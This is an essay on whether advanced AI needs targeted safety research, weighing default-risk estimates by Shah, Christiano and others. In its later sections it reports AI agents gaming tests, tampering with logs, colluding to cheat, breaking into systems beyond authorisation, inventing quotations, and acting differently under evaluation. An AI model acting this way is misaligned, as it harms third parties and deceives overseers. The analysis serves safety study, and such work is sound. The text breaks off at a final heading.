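# Does humanity need targeted research to avoid bad outcomes from advanced AI, and on which problems?

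## What does it mean to say that AI needs research in advance?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is the study of how people can build and use AI systems without serious harm. Much of it deals with systems already on the market. Some researchers also work on dangers they expect from far more powerful systems, because those systems may arrive before anyone finds the solutions. They study, for example, how to train an AI that will not deceive its developers, or how rival governments could check that each is keeping an agreement. People disagree about whether the world needs this advance work. The disagreement also affects which problems researchers should choose, since there is less reason to spend limited effort on a problem that companies would solve anyway.

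The dispute mostly concerns transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined this roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky was then choosing priorities for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project and wanted to be able to recognise such AI if it came, so he added a more detailed test that an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives the transition. It could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or a technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.

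The term is deliberately broader than two other common terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. An AI that sped up one important science and could do little else would be neither, but might still be transformative.

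In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment narrowly. He calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges, still counts as aligned because it was trying to serve the operator and was only wrong about a fact. Even a perfectly aligned AI could misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. It could also faithfully serve an operator with terrible aims. Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise, since nobody knows exactly what "trying" means for a machine, and he treats clarifying "what the operator wants" as part of the problem.

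The worst outcomes under discussion are existential catastrophes. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 to cover outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that extinction alone is a poor criterion. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Extinction also leaves out cases that seem about as bad, such as a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, or an oppressive regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world. People living under such a regime could not be certain that it was permanent. Partly for this reason, Greaves favours a definition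 based on expected value, which weighs possible futures by their probability.

### Takeoff, the default outcome and targeted research

How much warning people get depends on the speed of the takeoff, the passage of AI from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI could pass human ability gradually, in many visible steps, or abruptly, in one jump that leaves little time to react. Bostrom's scale, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, runs from decades or centuries, through months or years, to minutes or days. Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever seen. The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine when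 it starts, so even a gradual one could begin next year.

The default outcome is what would happen if nobody made a special effort beyond ordinary commercial, academic and government work. That ordinary work includes some work on safety. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky imagines companies that test their systems and repair the faults they find, because they need some level of safety to sell them. When a customer-service AI gives out false information, its makers penalise this in training, and it happens less often. Later, much stronger AIs fake research data and steal money. The makers respond in the same way and the incidents again become rarer, but this time because the AIs have learned not to get caught. The story illustrates what could happen, and Karnofsky leaves the arguments for it to other essays. Someone who expects the repairs to be genuine may assume much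 the same default effort but predict a better outcome.

What counts as special effort also changes over time. Google DeepMind now has a head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan (Fortune, 2026). A decade earlier, such a post would probably have looked like special effort. An estimate made in 2026 of what would happen by default has to include the work that company safety teams will do anyway.

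Targeted research is work begun in advance on a named problem, technical or institutional, because a solution may otherwise come too late. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, list three kinds of effort to reduce risk: basic research into methods of controlling AI that still work as systems grow, persuading developers to use those methods, and creating conditions in which developers can be careful. The last two matter because a control method reduces risk only if it is used, and developers racing to be first may cut their safety research, refuse delays for testing, or reject a method that makes their system slower or more expensive to run.

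### A difference between two risks

To say that AI needs research in advance is to make a comparison. The value of a piece of work depends on how far it changes the chance of a bad outcome:

value of the work = chance of the bad outcome without it − chance of the bad outcome with it

Both chances must refer to the same outcome, whether extinction or something milder. "Without it" means the default case, in which all the ordinary effort still happens.

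The case for research depends on how much the research would reduce the risk of catastrophe, not on how high that risk is by default. In an invented example, an optimist thinks that the default risk is 10% and that a research programme would cut it to 5%. A pessimist thinks that the default risk is 80% and that the same programme would cut it to 79%. The optimist expects the programme to remove five percentage points of risk and the pessimist expects it to remove one, so the optimist has five times as much reason to pay for the research, despite being much less worried about AI.

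Research can't remove more risk than there is, so an optimist who puts the default risk at 0.1% can hope to reduce it by a tenth of a percentage point at most. Whether that is worth doing depends on the stakes. Greaves notes that existential catastrophes are so large that even a tiny cut in their probability could plausibly have very high expected value, though she adds that how bad extinction itself would be depends on contested questions in ethics. Karnofsky reports that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%. Because these are estimates of the level of risk, not of how much anyone could reduce it, we can infer little from them about what research would achieve.

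The same arithmetic applies to single problems. A problem's default risk is the chance that it leads to disaster if nobody solves it, multiplied by the chance that nobody solves it in time. Suppose one problem has a 20% chance of ending in disaster if left unsolved, but companies are 95% likely to solve it for commercial reasons. The default risk is 20% of 5%, or 1%, so even perfect research could reduce it by only one percentage point. Suppose a second problem has a 4% chance of ending in disaster if left unsolved, but ordinary work is only 25% likely to solve it. Its default risk is 4% of 75%, or 3%. Research that raised the chance of a timely solution to 75% would cut that risk to 1%, a gain of two points. The second problem is therefore the better one to work on, although it is only a fifth as likely to end in disaster if left unsolved. Formal methods of ranking problems also include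 cost and how much work a problem already gets, but they too depend on an estimate of the default risk.

That estimate is hard to make because nobody can observe both the world with the research and the world without it. People therefore argue from incentives, trends in AI and how societies have handled other dangers.

### Would the world manage "just fine"?

Luke Muehlhauser made an early attempt to argue this way when he was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Will the world’s elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), he asked whether leading decision-makers could handle human-level AI, and whatever came after it, without the special efforts that Bostrom and the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary.

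He gave four reasons for concern. Otherwise intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many who had believed AI was close had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly. AI might also arrive suddenly.

He weighed these against an argument for hope, whose structure he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. Visible signals will probably come before AI, since progress in vision, speech, games and robotics has mostly been smooth. If decision-makers see the signals, they will probably take safety measures, as they did with asteroids, and they have a selfish reason to do so because a disaster would harm powerful people too. If they do take measures, these will probably be enough, partly because early AI systems can help make later ones safe.

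Muehlhauser did not endorse this argument, and he objected to each of its three steps. He put the chance of no visible signals above 10%, noted that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to fall short. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all three would hold only about 51% of the time. The chance of a good outcome would be at least that high, because things could also go well by some other route.

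About two weeks later, in *Elites and AI: Stated Opinions*, Muehlhauser answered "probably not" and called for more investigation. He also collected other people's views, but warned that the sample was not representative. The economist James Miller feared that two rival powers might both see the danger and still rush, each afraid that the other would develop advanced AI first. He also worried that investors might back reckless projects, because if failure ended the world, their money would be worthless anyway. Christiano was more hopeful. He expected each hard problem of controlling AI to follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, and he thought that poor control would give companies a strong economic incentive to improve it. His argument relies on a gradual takeoff, because an abrupt one would leave no slightly easier problem to practise on.

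MIRI then looked for evidence in history, and Muehlhauser reported Jonah Sinick's first findings in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). Sinick, who had been among the optimists in the earlier collection, judged the 2008 financial crisis the most useful comparison of those he examined. The crisis hurt a very wide range of people, including many powerful ones, yet they failed to foresee and prevent it. Officials had dismissed warnings about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. He called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would cope with AI. The response to chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, might be a counterexample, because governments dealt with that global danger surprisingly fast. None of this is strong evidence, since Sinick's account of the financial crisis rested on one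 book and he had studied the ozone case only briefly. MIRI said that it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

Answering Muehlhauser's question would also not be enough to settle the decision it was meant to inform. Even if elites would probably fail, research might make almost no difference, as with the pessimist who expects to lower the risk from 80% to 79%. Research might also halve the remaining risk even if elites would probably succeed.

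### Four answers still in play

The question is no longer remote, as it was in 2013. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and has been checked by computer. Earlier that year, a Claude model finished a programming task in 14 hours that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, according to Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement on the pace of development, which says that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

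Four answers to Muehlhauser's question still have serious defenders:

- Developers, markets and governments will fix problems as they appear, as several AI researchers argued in interviews in 2019.
- Some problems will stay unsolved until it is too late unless people start on them now, so the world needs targeted research.
- Later and more capable AI systems can do the research better than people can today, so most of it can wait.
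- Research will not be ready in time, so development must slow down or stop.

These answers differ on how high the risk is without targeted research and how much the research would lower it. People who trust developers to react think the risk is already low without it. People who would leave the research to later AI may think that risk is high, but they doubt that research done now would add much to what AI will do anyway. Advocates of a slowdown think the risk stays high even with the research, at least at the present speed of AI development.

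Someone can hold more than one of these positions. In a June 2026 post quoted by Scientific American, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up. Slowing down is then a way to give research time to work. The answer can also vary from problem to problem. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a period in which AI takes over research and greatly speeds up technology. They accept that aligned superintelligence could solve some of that period's challenges, but not all, and they think that many will not go well unless people prepare.

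## Will developers fix dangerous AI as problems appear?

In 2019 AI Impacts looked for good reasons to expect that advanced AI will be safe without special effort. Asya Bergal and Robert Long conducted most of its *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*. They spoke to Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, the AI researcher Adam Gleave, the economist Robin Hanson, and Paul Christiano, who had already been hopeful about commercial incentives in Muehlhauser's 2013 collection. Shah, Christiano and Gleave, who worked on AI safety themselves, thought the danger was real but smaller than people at MIRI believed.

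### From small failures to real repairs

Shah gave the fullest version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He argued that AI improves gradually, so weaker systems will come before overwhelming ones. The weaker systems will fail first, in ways well short of extinction, and developers will notice. Nobody wants to build an AI that works against its makers, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, so developers will find and fix the cause of each failure before they build something stronger.

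Shah imagined an AI twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four times, perhaps in quick succession. He ruled out a world that has the first of these for a few months and then suddenly has one 10,000 times as capable. He wanted enough time between steps to correct things.

The obvious objection to this argument is that an AI could hide its aims until it is strong enough to win. Shah agreed that almost any route to extinction would involve deception, because people would switch the AI off if they saw what it was doing. But he strongly expected that people would already have caught an earlier, clumsier system trying to deceive them, much as children try to deceive long before they are good at it.

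Shah's example of developers responding to a problem was fairness. Someone noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly, and a great deal of research soon followed. Companies kept selling the systems meanwhile, which Shah thought was right because he believed the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is rather weak support for the last step of the argument. It shows that researchers will take up a problem, but Shah wrote a few months later that nobody thought the fairness problem was solved.

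Gleave added that developers have a commercial reason to work on safety problems, because many profitable uses of AI need partial solutions to them. For example, programmers had found that they often could not write down exactly what they wanted a system to achieve, so they were turning to systems that learn by imitating people. Hanson expected progress to come from many small tools rather than from a single discovery that changed everything at once. He also doubted that a clever AI working for people would be especially dangerous, because in economists' models the losses from employing an agent cleverer than oneself tend to be limited. Shah called this claim about limited losses "crazy" for perfectly rational agents, and said he had searched for papers supporting it and not found many.

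Expertise in neural networks does not make someone especially well placed to judge whether developers will fix dangerous AI as problems appear, because little of the question is computer science. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, observed that most of the people she had interviewed were technical researchers, but much of their optimism rested on claims about how institutions behave and how technologies develop. She thought economists or sociologists might be better able than safety researchers to answer whether AI researchers will stop and repair a broken system, or patch it and release it again. Shah and Christiano both told her that studies of how institutions had handled comparable problems could change their minds.

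### Is racing a bad trade?

A company that stops to make repairs may fall behind its rivals, but Rohin Shah thought this worry was overdone. In his newsletter's summary of the interviews, he argued that a company that races a little faster gains a little more power over the future but slightly raises the chance that everyone dies, itself included. That is a bad trade for each company, so caution is the best policy for all of them even without an agreement. In the interview he contrasted this with nuclear deterrence, where each side needs to be able to destroy the other, whereas nobody gains anything from being able to cause an AI catastrophe.

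How bad the trade is depends on what winning is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company values survival at 100 units and that the risk of extinction is 5% if it takes care. Its expected payoff is 95. Racing would raise the risk to 6% and win a lead worth one extra unit, for an expected payoff of 94% of 101, or just under 95, so the company does slightly better by holding back. If the lead were worth ten units, the expected payoff from racing would be 94% of 110, or about 103, and a purely selfish company would race. It would also race for the one-unit lead if it wrongly believed that racing added only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk.

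Shah named both of these exceptions, saying he would worry more if the danger were real and some developers did not believe in it, or if a small lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. He doubted that the first human-level AI would give anyone such an advantage, and he expected capabilities to keep improving without any point at which somebody had won. The first exception seems to me harder to dismiss. As a reader of the newsletter pointed out, it takes only one developer, or a few, who fail to see the problem, and they could put everyone at risk even if all the others judged the danger correctly.

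### What Shah's 90% covers

Shah put the chance that things go well by default at about 90%. Others have repeated that number with several different meanings. AI Impacts gave the most careful version, a roughly 90% chance that, without additional intervention by current longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future), advanced AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans". The remaining 10% covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with ours. It excludes people using AI to do terrible things. It also excludes a future in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI until they no longer have a say, which Shah said still seemed "totally possible".

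His default also contains a lot of safety research. He imagined that the AI safety field vanished in 2019, but that its existing work survived and conscientious AI researchers outside it carried on. The 10% is the risk that remains despite that research. We can therefore learn from it about the value of extra work by one community, but very little about a world in which nobody works on safety. Later events can't test the estimate, because the field did not vanish, and Shah went on to lead a safety team at one of the biggest AI companies.

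He gave a second number for an abrupt takeoff. If AI went from below human level to far above it within about a week, he put the chance of doom at 70%, perhaps more, though he trusted this figure less than the others because he found such a world hard to picture. Taken together, the two numbers limit how likely he can have thought an abrupt takeoff was. Write *a* for the chance that takeoff is abrupt and *g* for the risk if it is gradual:

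10% = 70% × *a* + *g* × (1 − *a*)

The probability of an abrupt takeoff, *a*, is at most one in seven, or about 14%, which would require a gradual takeoff to carry no risk at all. If a gradual takeoff carries a 5% risk, *a* is about 8%, and the abrupt takeoff, though unlikely, still accounts for more than half of the total risk. Someone who accepted both of Shah's conditional figures (70% for an abrupt takeoff and 5% for a gradual one) but thought the two equally likely would put the total risk at 37.5%. Shah and the pessimists could therefore disagree greatly about the total risk even if they differed only on how likely an abrupt takeoff is.

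None of these figures is very reliable. In a comment on Bergal's post about the interview, Shah wrote that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. Gleave's best-known figure from the interviews is about yet another question, how hard the problem is. He gave about a 10% probability that it is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests, in which any design is unsafe unless it rests on mathematical principles.

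### Christiano's 10% is a different quantity

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano also said 10%, but he was estimating a loss of expected value, so the matching figure doesn't show that he agreed with Shah. He thought the future was 10% worse, on average, than it would be if people could be sure of aligning AI. That could mean a 10% chance of losing everything, or a 20% chance of losing half. He suspected that even an unaligned AI would probably be "not that bad", so he could consistently have thought that the chance of failing to align AI was well above 10%. He also said that he had made the number up, and that it would be higher if AI came soon.

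Christiano thought good research could cut the loss from 10% of the future's value to 5%. If a thousand people working for twenty years could achieve this, one more person might contribute a thousandth of the reduction, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value. He called this a good deal, since the problem looked solvable and hardly anyone was working on it.

The 10% is as low as it is because of what he called saving throws, a term from role-playing games for a last roll of the dice that can avert a disaster. There may be no real problem. If there is one, researchers may solve it on paper in advance, or developers may cope by trying things as they go, or people may see the danger and decline to build the system. He put the odds that a serious problem exists at about two to one, and the chance of a solution on paper at one in three or better. Suppose that each of the other two rescues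 works half the time when it is needed (these halves are invented). The chance that all four fail is then

2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 11%

Christiano noted that the failures are not independent, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to be too incompetent to hold back. If the last two rescues always failed together, his estimate would double to 22%. He also noted that partial success in one place can make up for weakness in another, which would lower the estimate.

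### Robust and fragile worlds

Christiano started from a low estimate, before looking at any argument about AI, because few things can each reduce the future's value by 10%. If a hundred things did so, only 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, of its potential value would remain.

A reader of Shah's newsletter asked why anyone should assume that the future is not that bleak. Christiano answered by imagining two kinds of world, a fragile one with a hundred such dangers and a robust one with none. The robust world's future is then worth tens of thousands of times as much (he used the round figure of 10,000). He concluded that unless we are nearly certain our world is fragile, almost all the expected value lies in the possibility that it is robust, and we should act mainly with that possibility in mind.

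The critic objected that this argument is about where value comes from and doesn't change the probability that our world is fragile. Suppose half of all worlds are fragile, and their dangers come from technologies nobody has invented yet. Then fragile and non-fragile worlds look alike today, and the chance that ours is fragile is still one half. The critic compared this to falling from a 90-storey building, where a net isn't made likely by the fact that most of the expected value lies in the cases where somebody happens to have put one up.

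I think the objection succeeds for forecasting, because the value of the worlds in which developers repair dangerous systems is irrelevant to whether they will repair them. Christiano's supporters replied that we can still use the argument to decide where to direct our efforts, but this assumes that effort can change the outcome in the worlds where most of the value is. Another reader noted that if robust worlds turn out well whatever anyone does, then work done in them is wasted, and we should plan for a fragile one.

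### Patches, and fixes that only appear to work

Shah identified the weakest step in his argument as his expectation that developers would correct the cause of a failure. He knew that others expected them to "hack around it" by fixing the surface problem and releasing the system again, and he said he was not sure why people's intuitions differed so much.

One reader gave an example from image generation. Until about 2014, researchers judged image-generating programs largely by how well they captured the whole range of pictures in their training data. Then a new method produced much more convincing pictures but left out entire classes of image. Researchers adopted new measures of quality and took some time to notice how badly the new programs did on the old one. The reader considered the later fixes mostly hacks and said the new programs still did worse on the old measure. Shah replied that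 people behave like this when little is at stake, and that someone who wants good-looking pictures may be right not to care about the old measure. He asked for an example of a patch that had caused real harm. In his view, people respond to a problem according to how bad it would be and how good the evidence for it is.

That is a sensible account of how people behave, but it doesn't cover the case the pessimists expect, in which the danger is extremely bad and the evidence for it stays ambiguous until late.

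Shah is now head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In an interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he said that a model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it handles, and that a change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly upset any of the others. When a safety problem turns up in a released model, the company therefore mostly relies on filters around the model, which it can change quickly, rather than changing the model itself. Shah said that filters cannot solve everything. He also said that the company cares about safety but can do only a few things for it at a time, so outsiders do best to think of AI companies as apathetic. His team advises, and the chief executive can overrule it.

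This falls between the two predictions of 2019. Developers respond to problems, and they can fix the cause when they train the next model. But a patch is quicker, and the deeper fix competes with everything else the company wants from that model. Gleave feared something like this in 2019. He complained that the field was nearly obsessed with flashy results, and he did not expect it to put much effort into making systems reliable until strong outside or commercial pressure forced it to.

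Trial and error can also fail even if every developer is conscientious. Suppose engineers try a hundred changes to a system that deceives its users. Ten of the changes remove the deception, thirty teach the system to hide it from the test, and sixty do nothing. The engineers keep the forty that pass, but three-quarters of those only hide the deception. Trying more changes leaves that proportion the same, so the engineers need a better test. This process underlies Karnofsky's story of companies whose AIs learn not to get caught, and according to Shah's summary, it is also MIRI's main reason for distrusting trial and error.

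An AI might behave differently when someone is testing it. Most engineering has much less of this problem, since a bridge does not change its behaviour during an inspection. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's statement that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

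### How much would a warning shot achieve?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable failure that shows people a danger before it becomes catastrophic. The argument from gradual progress relies on such failures. In December 2022, Christiano described the effects he expected them to have in a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, which Alfour's company Conjecture published. He expected AI developers to put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risk looked. He also expected concern to delay development by three to six months if the signs were significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case where the danger was grave.

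He also described a warning from a laboratory experiment that he thought would convince the leading companies. A weak AI tries to cheat and an overseer corrects it. Stronger versions behave well until one is strong enough to disable the overseer and does so, with no failed attempts in between. This would show that a long record of good behaviour can end without notice.

Alfour doubted that it would work. He thought that companies would dismiss bad behaviour in a laboratory, and that an AI outside the laboratory would not try anything until it had the power to succeed. He expected alignment to get 1% to 5% of investment, and thought it would be hard to tell real safety spending from public relations. Christiano conceded that his own hope could fail in several ways. People might see the demonstration but still not know how to fix the problem, so the world would pause briefly and move on. The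 deception might appear in the real world without having appeared in an experiment. Methods that rely on human judges might also work well up to human level and fail just beyond it.

So even the optimists in this debate were counting on a delay of a year or two at most. That is enough only if developers can fix the problem in that time, and a warning won't speed up the fix unless people have already begun the research.

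### Where Shah and Christiano stand in 2026

Shah has changed his mind less than Christiano. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an earlier interview, he said that nobody had a compelling argument that AI would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. In the 2026 interview he still thinks catastrophic misalignment is unlikely, and still expects developers to see many of the problems in advance and act on them. He now also argues that because developers reward a system for what it achieves over a week or perhaps a month, it would most naturally learn to pursue a high score over that period, by cheating if necessary. Taking over the world would serve only a much longer-term goal. He works on the problem because a system could still develop such a goal, though he doesn't expect it to.

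Some of what he says in 2026 makes the older argument less reassuring, though. He takes little comfort from the good behaviour of present models, because the problems that first worried him arise when people can no longer follow an AI's reasoning, and that had mostly not happened yet. At some point AI becomes strong enough to take over, and methods tested on weaker systems must keep working past that point, even if the AI knows where it is. He expects capabilities to grow smoothly, but says a model's tendency to do harm could change considerably between versions because it depends on small details of the final training. If so, the way AI fails might change suddenly even while its capabilities grow gradually. He also thinks that in an intelligence explosion, when AI does the research, progress would still be smooth relative to the computing power and labour used, but very fast in calendar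 time.

Christiano has become far more worried. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defines a takeover as a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He called this "something like a coin flip" within three years if development goes as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would act to make it less likely. A few days later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much.

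These numbers are only roughly comparable to the one from 2019, which measured lost value and had no deadline. A 50% chance of takeover would match a 10% loss of value only if a takeover destroyed a fifth of what the future is worth, and Christiano now says that many people would probably die and that human self-determination would end. His outlook has clearly darkened, even allowing for the condition that nobody slows down. But this isn't simply a reversal, because he said in 2019 that the loss would be greater if AI came soon.

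The speed of AI progress is a large part of the change. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He now sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking as a private citizen. According to Patel, he still expects ordinary repairs, such as better grading and fixes for cheating, to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

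In 2019 the optimists expected AI to advance without a sudden jump and developers to have time to correct each failure before the next step. Someone can now expect gradual progress and still doubt that developers will have enough time. Christiano's example is security, a much better understood problem than alignment. He thinks the leading companies protect their systems too poorly to slow down safely, because a rival could steal the technology and carry on, and he estimates that fixing this would take at least some months and possibly a year.

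## What does the record show about fixing problems as they appear?

The optimists of 2019 predicted that developers would notice each small failure and fix its cause before building anything stronger. People can now check this prediction against what happened in 2026, when some AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, did harmful things that nobody had asked for. The companies running these agents have published enough to show how soon they noticed and what they fixed.

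### Is alignment already happening?

In November 2025, before the worst of these failures, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on AI safety at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued that alignment was more or less happening by default. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he left paid work in the field a month later because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

Garriga-Alonso's evidence was the behaviour of language models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Companies were training them with more and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. He saw the models get better at following their developers' intentions, although safety researchers had long feared that training on an imperfect score would give an AI goals that nobody intended. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a model playing a stock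 trader used inside information and then hid it, but it almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it. Cundy and Gleave trained a model to satisfy a lie detector that read its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. Models also write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the chain of thought, and Garriga-Alonso knew of no case in which a model had used it to scheme to take over the world.

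He expected the existing tools to be enough, with each aligned model helping people to align the next. Transformer quotes him as writing that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", because no new model will suddenly give anyone a decisive advantage. This is roughly the argument Shah made in 2019, now with six more years of evidence. Others also became more optimistic. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress.

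Some readers had not found models to be as honest as Garriga-Alonso described. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it had invented them. When he insisted on real ones, it invented more. Another reader called this an ordinary error, since a model guessing at a document's contents will naturally guess something that fits the request. The first reader answered that the model never said it couldn't read the file, and that its inventions were just what would have earned high marks in training. Garriga-Alonso conceded that such errors might be a kind of lie that is hard to remove. Someone else pointed to Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible tasks despite instructions to report that they were impossible. An AI developer then offered to report the problem with the document, and the first reader replied that the company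 would probably patch that one case and hide the general tendency.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He expects developers to cope if they only have to train away bad behaviour that they can detect, but he worries that detection will stop working. A person can still read the record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, which gives developers a correct answer to train towards. Nobody has that answer once an AI's actions are too complex for people to follow. No program can verify that a long business plan is harmless in the way that a computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof.

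Hubinger also distinguishes three ways in which training could produce a dangerous AI, and in early 2024 he gave each a chance of being catastrophic:

- Learning to predict text, the first stage of training, could produce a harmful agent by itself (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning could bring out a harmful character that the model had picked up from its training text (10–15%).
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could reward an AI for gathering money and influence. An AI with lasting goals of its own would then have a reason to behave well in training, so that nobody changed them (20–25%).

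He has since cut the first figure to 1–5%, because larger models trained on text have not turned into agents. He gives no new figures for the other two. Developers have encountered harmful characters, but only ones that were easy to spot, and they had barely begun the long-task training that worries him most. If his other two estimates stayed the same and the three dangers were independent, the total risk would have fallen only from about 32–43% to about 29–39%. The good behaviour that persuaded Garriga-Alonso is mostly evidence against the smallest of the three dangers.

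The two men agree fairly well about the models of 2025 but disagree about how far anyone can extrapolate from them. Jan Leike, who heads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is hopeful that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. But he told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet, and he added that a problem can be solvable without having been solved.

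### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company later let three outsiders work on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, an independent group that tests AI models, and the third from Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that within one week about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack, which grew out of the cheating. Agents also tried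 to tamper with logs so that the scoring program would accept their answers.

OpenAI then began to publish other cases and had described 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and took 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another spent someone else's cryptocurrency. Both agents wrote reasoning that questioned whether they should do this, and then went ahead. All four cases that OpenAI added in October dated from June, but the company had learned of three only in August or September.

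The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents, which it announced on 30 July, and later a fourth, and it published an assessment of all four in September. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. According to the model's instructions, it had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

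The case that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, from its most powerful class of models. The model released harmful software, which 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic first took such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then re-ran the model from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model more often admitted that it might do harm but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It attributes the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

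Part of this record supports the optimists of 2019. The agents' failures were clumsy and far from catastrophic. Shah had expected to catch early attempts at deception, and the investigators at OpenAI found some. By contrast, Alfour, the sceptic in the 2022 debate with Christiano, had thought an AI outside the laboratory would try nothing until it could succeed. But these agents were trying to get high test scores and had no plan to take over the world, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI with such a plan would act.

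The record on noticing problems is worse. Anthropic's fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, after the later Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had also attacked real systems. Shah's argument depends on developers finding and fixing one failure before they build the next, stronger system, but Anthropic built several before it found this one. Many of the failures were visible in plain text in the agents' reasoning, but nobody read it in time. These were the detectable kind of failure that Hubinger was confident developers could handle.

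### From 39% to 3.1%

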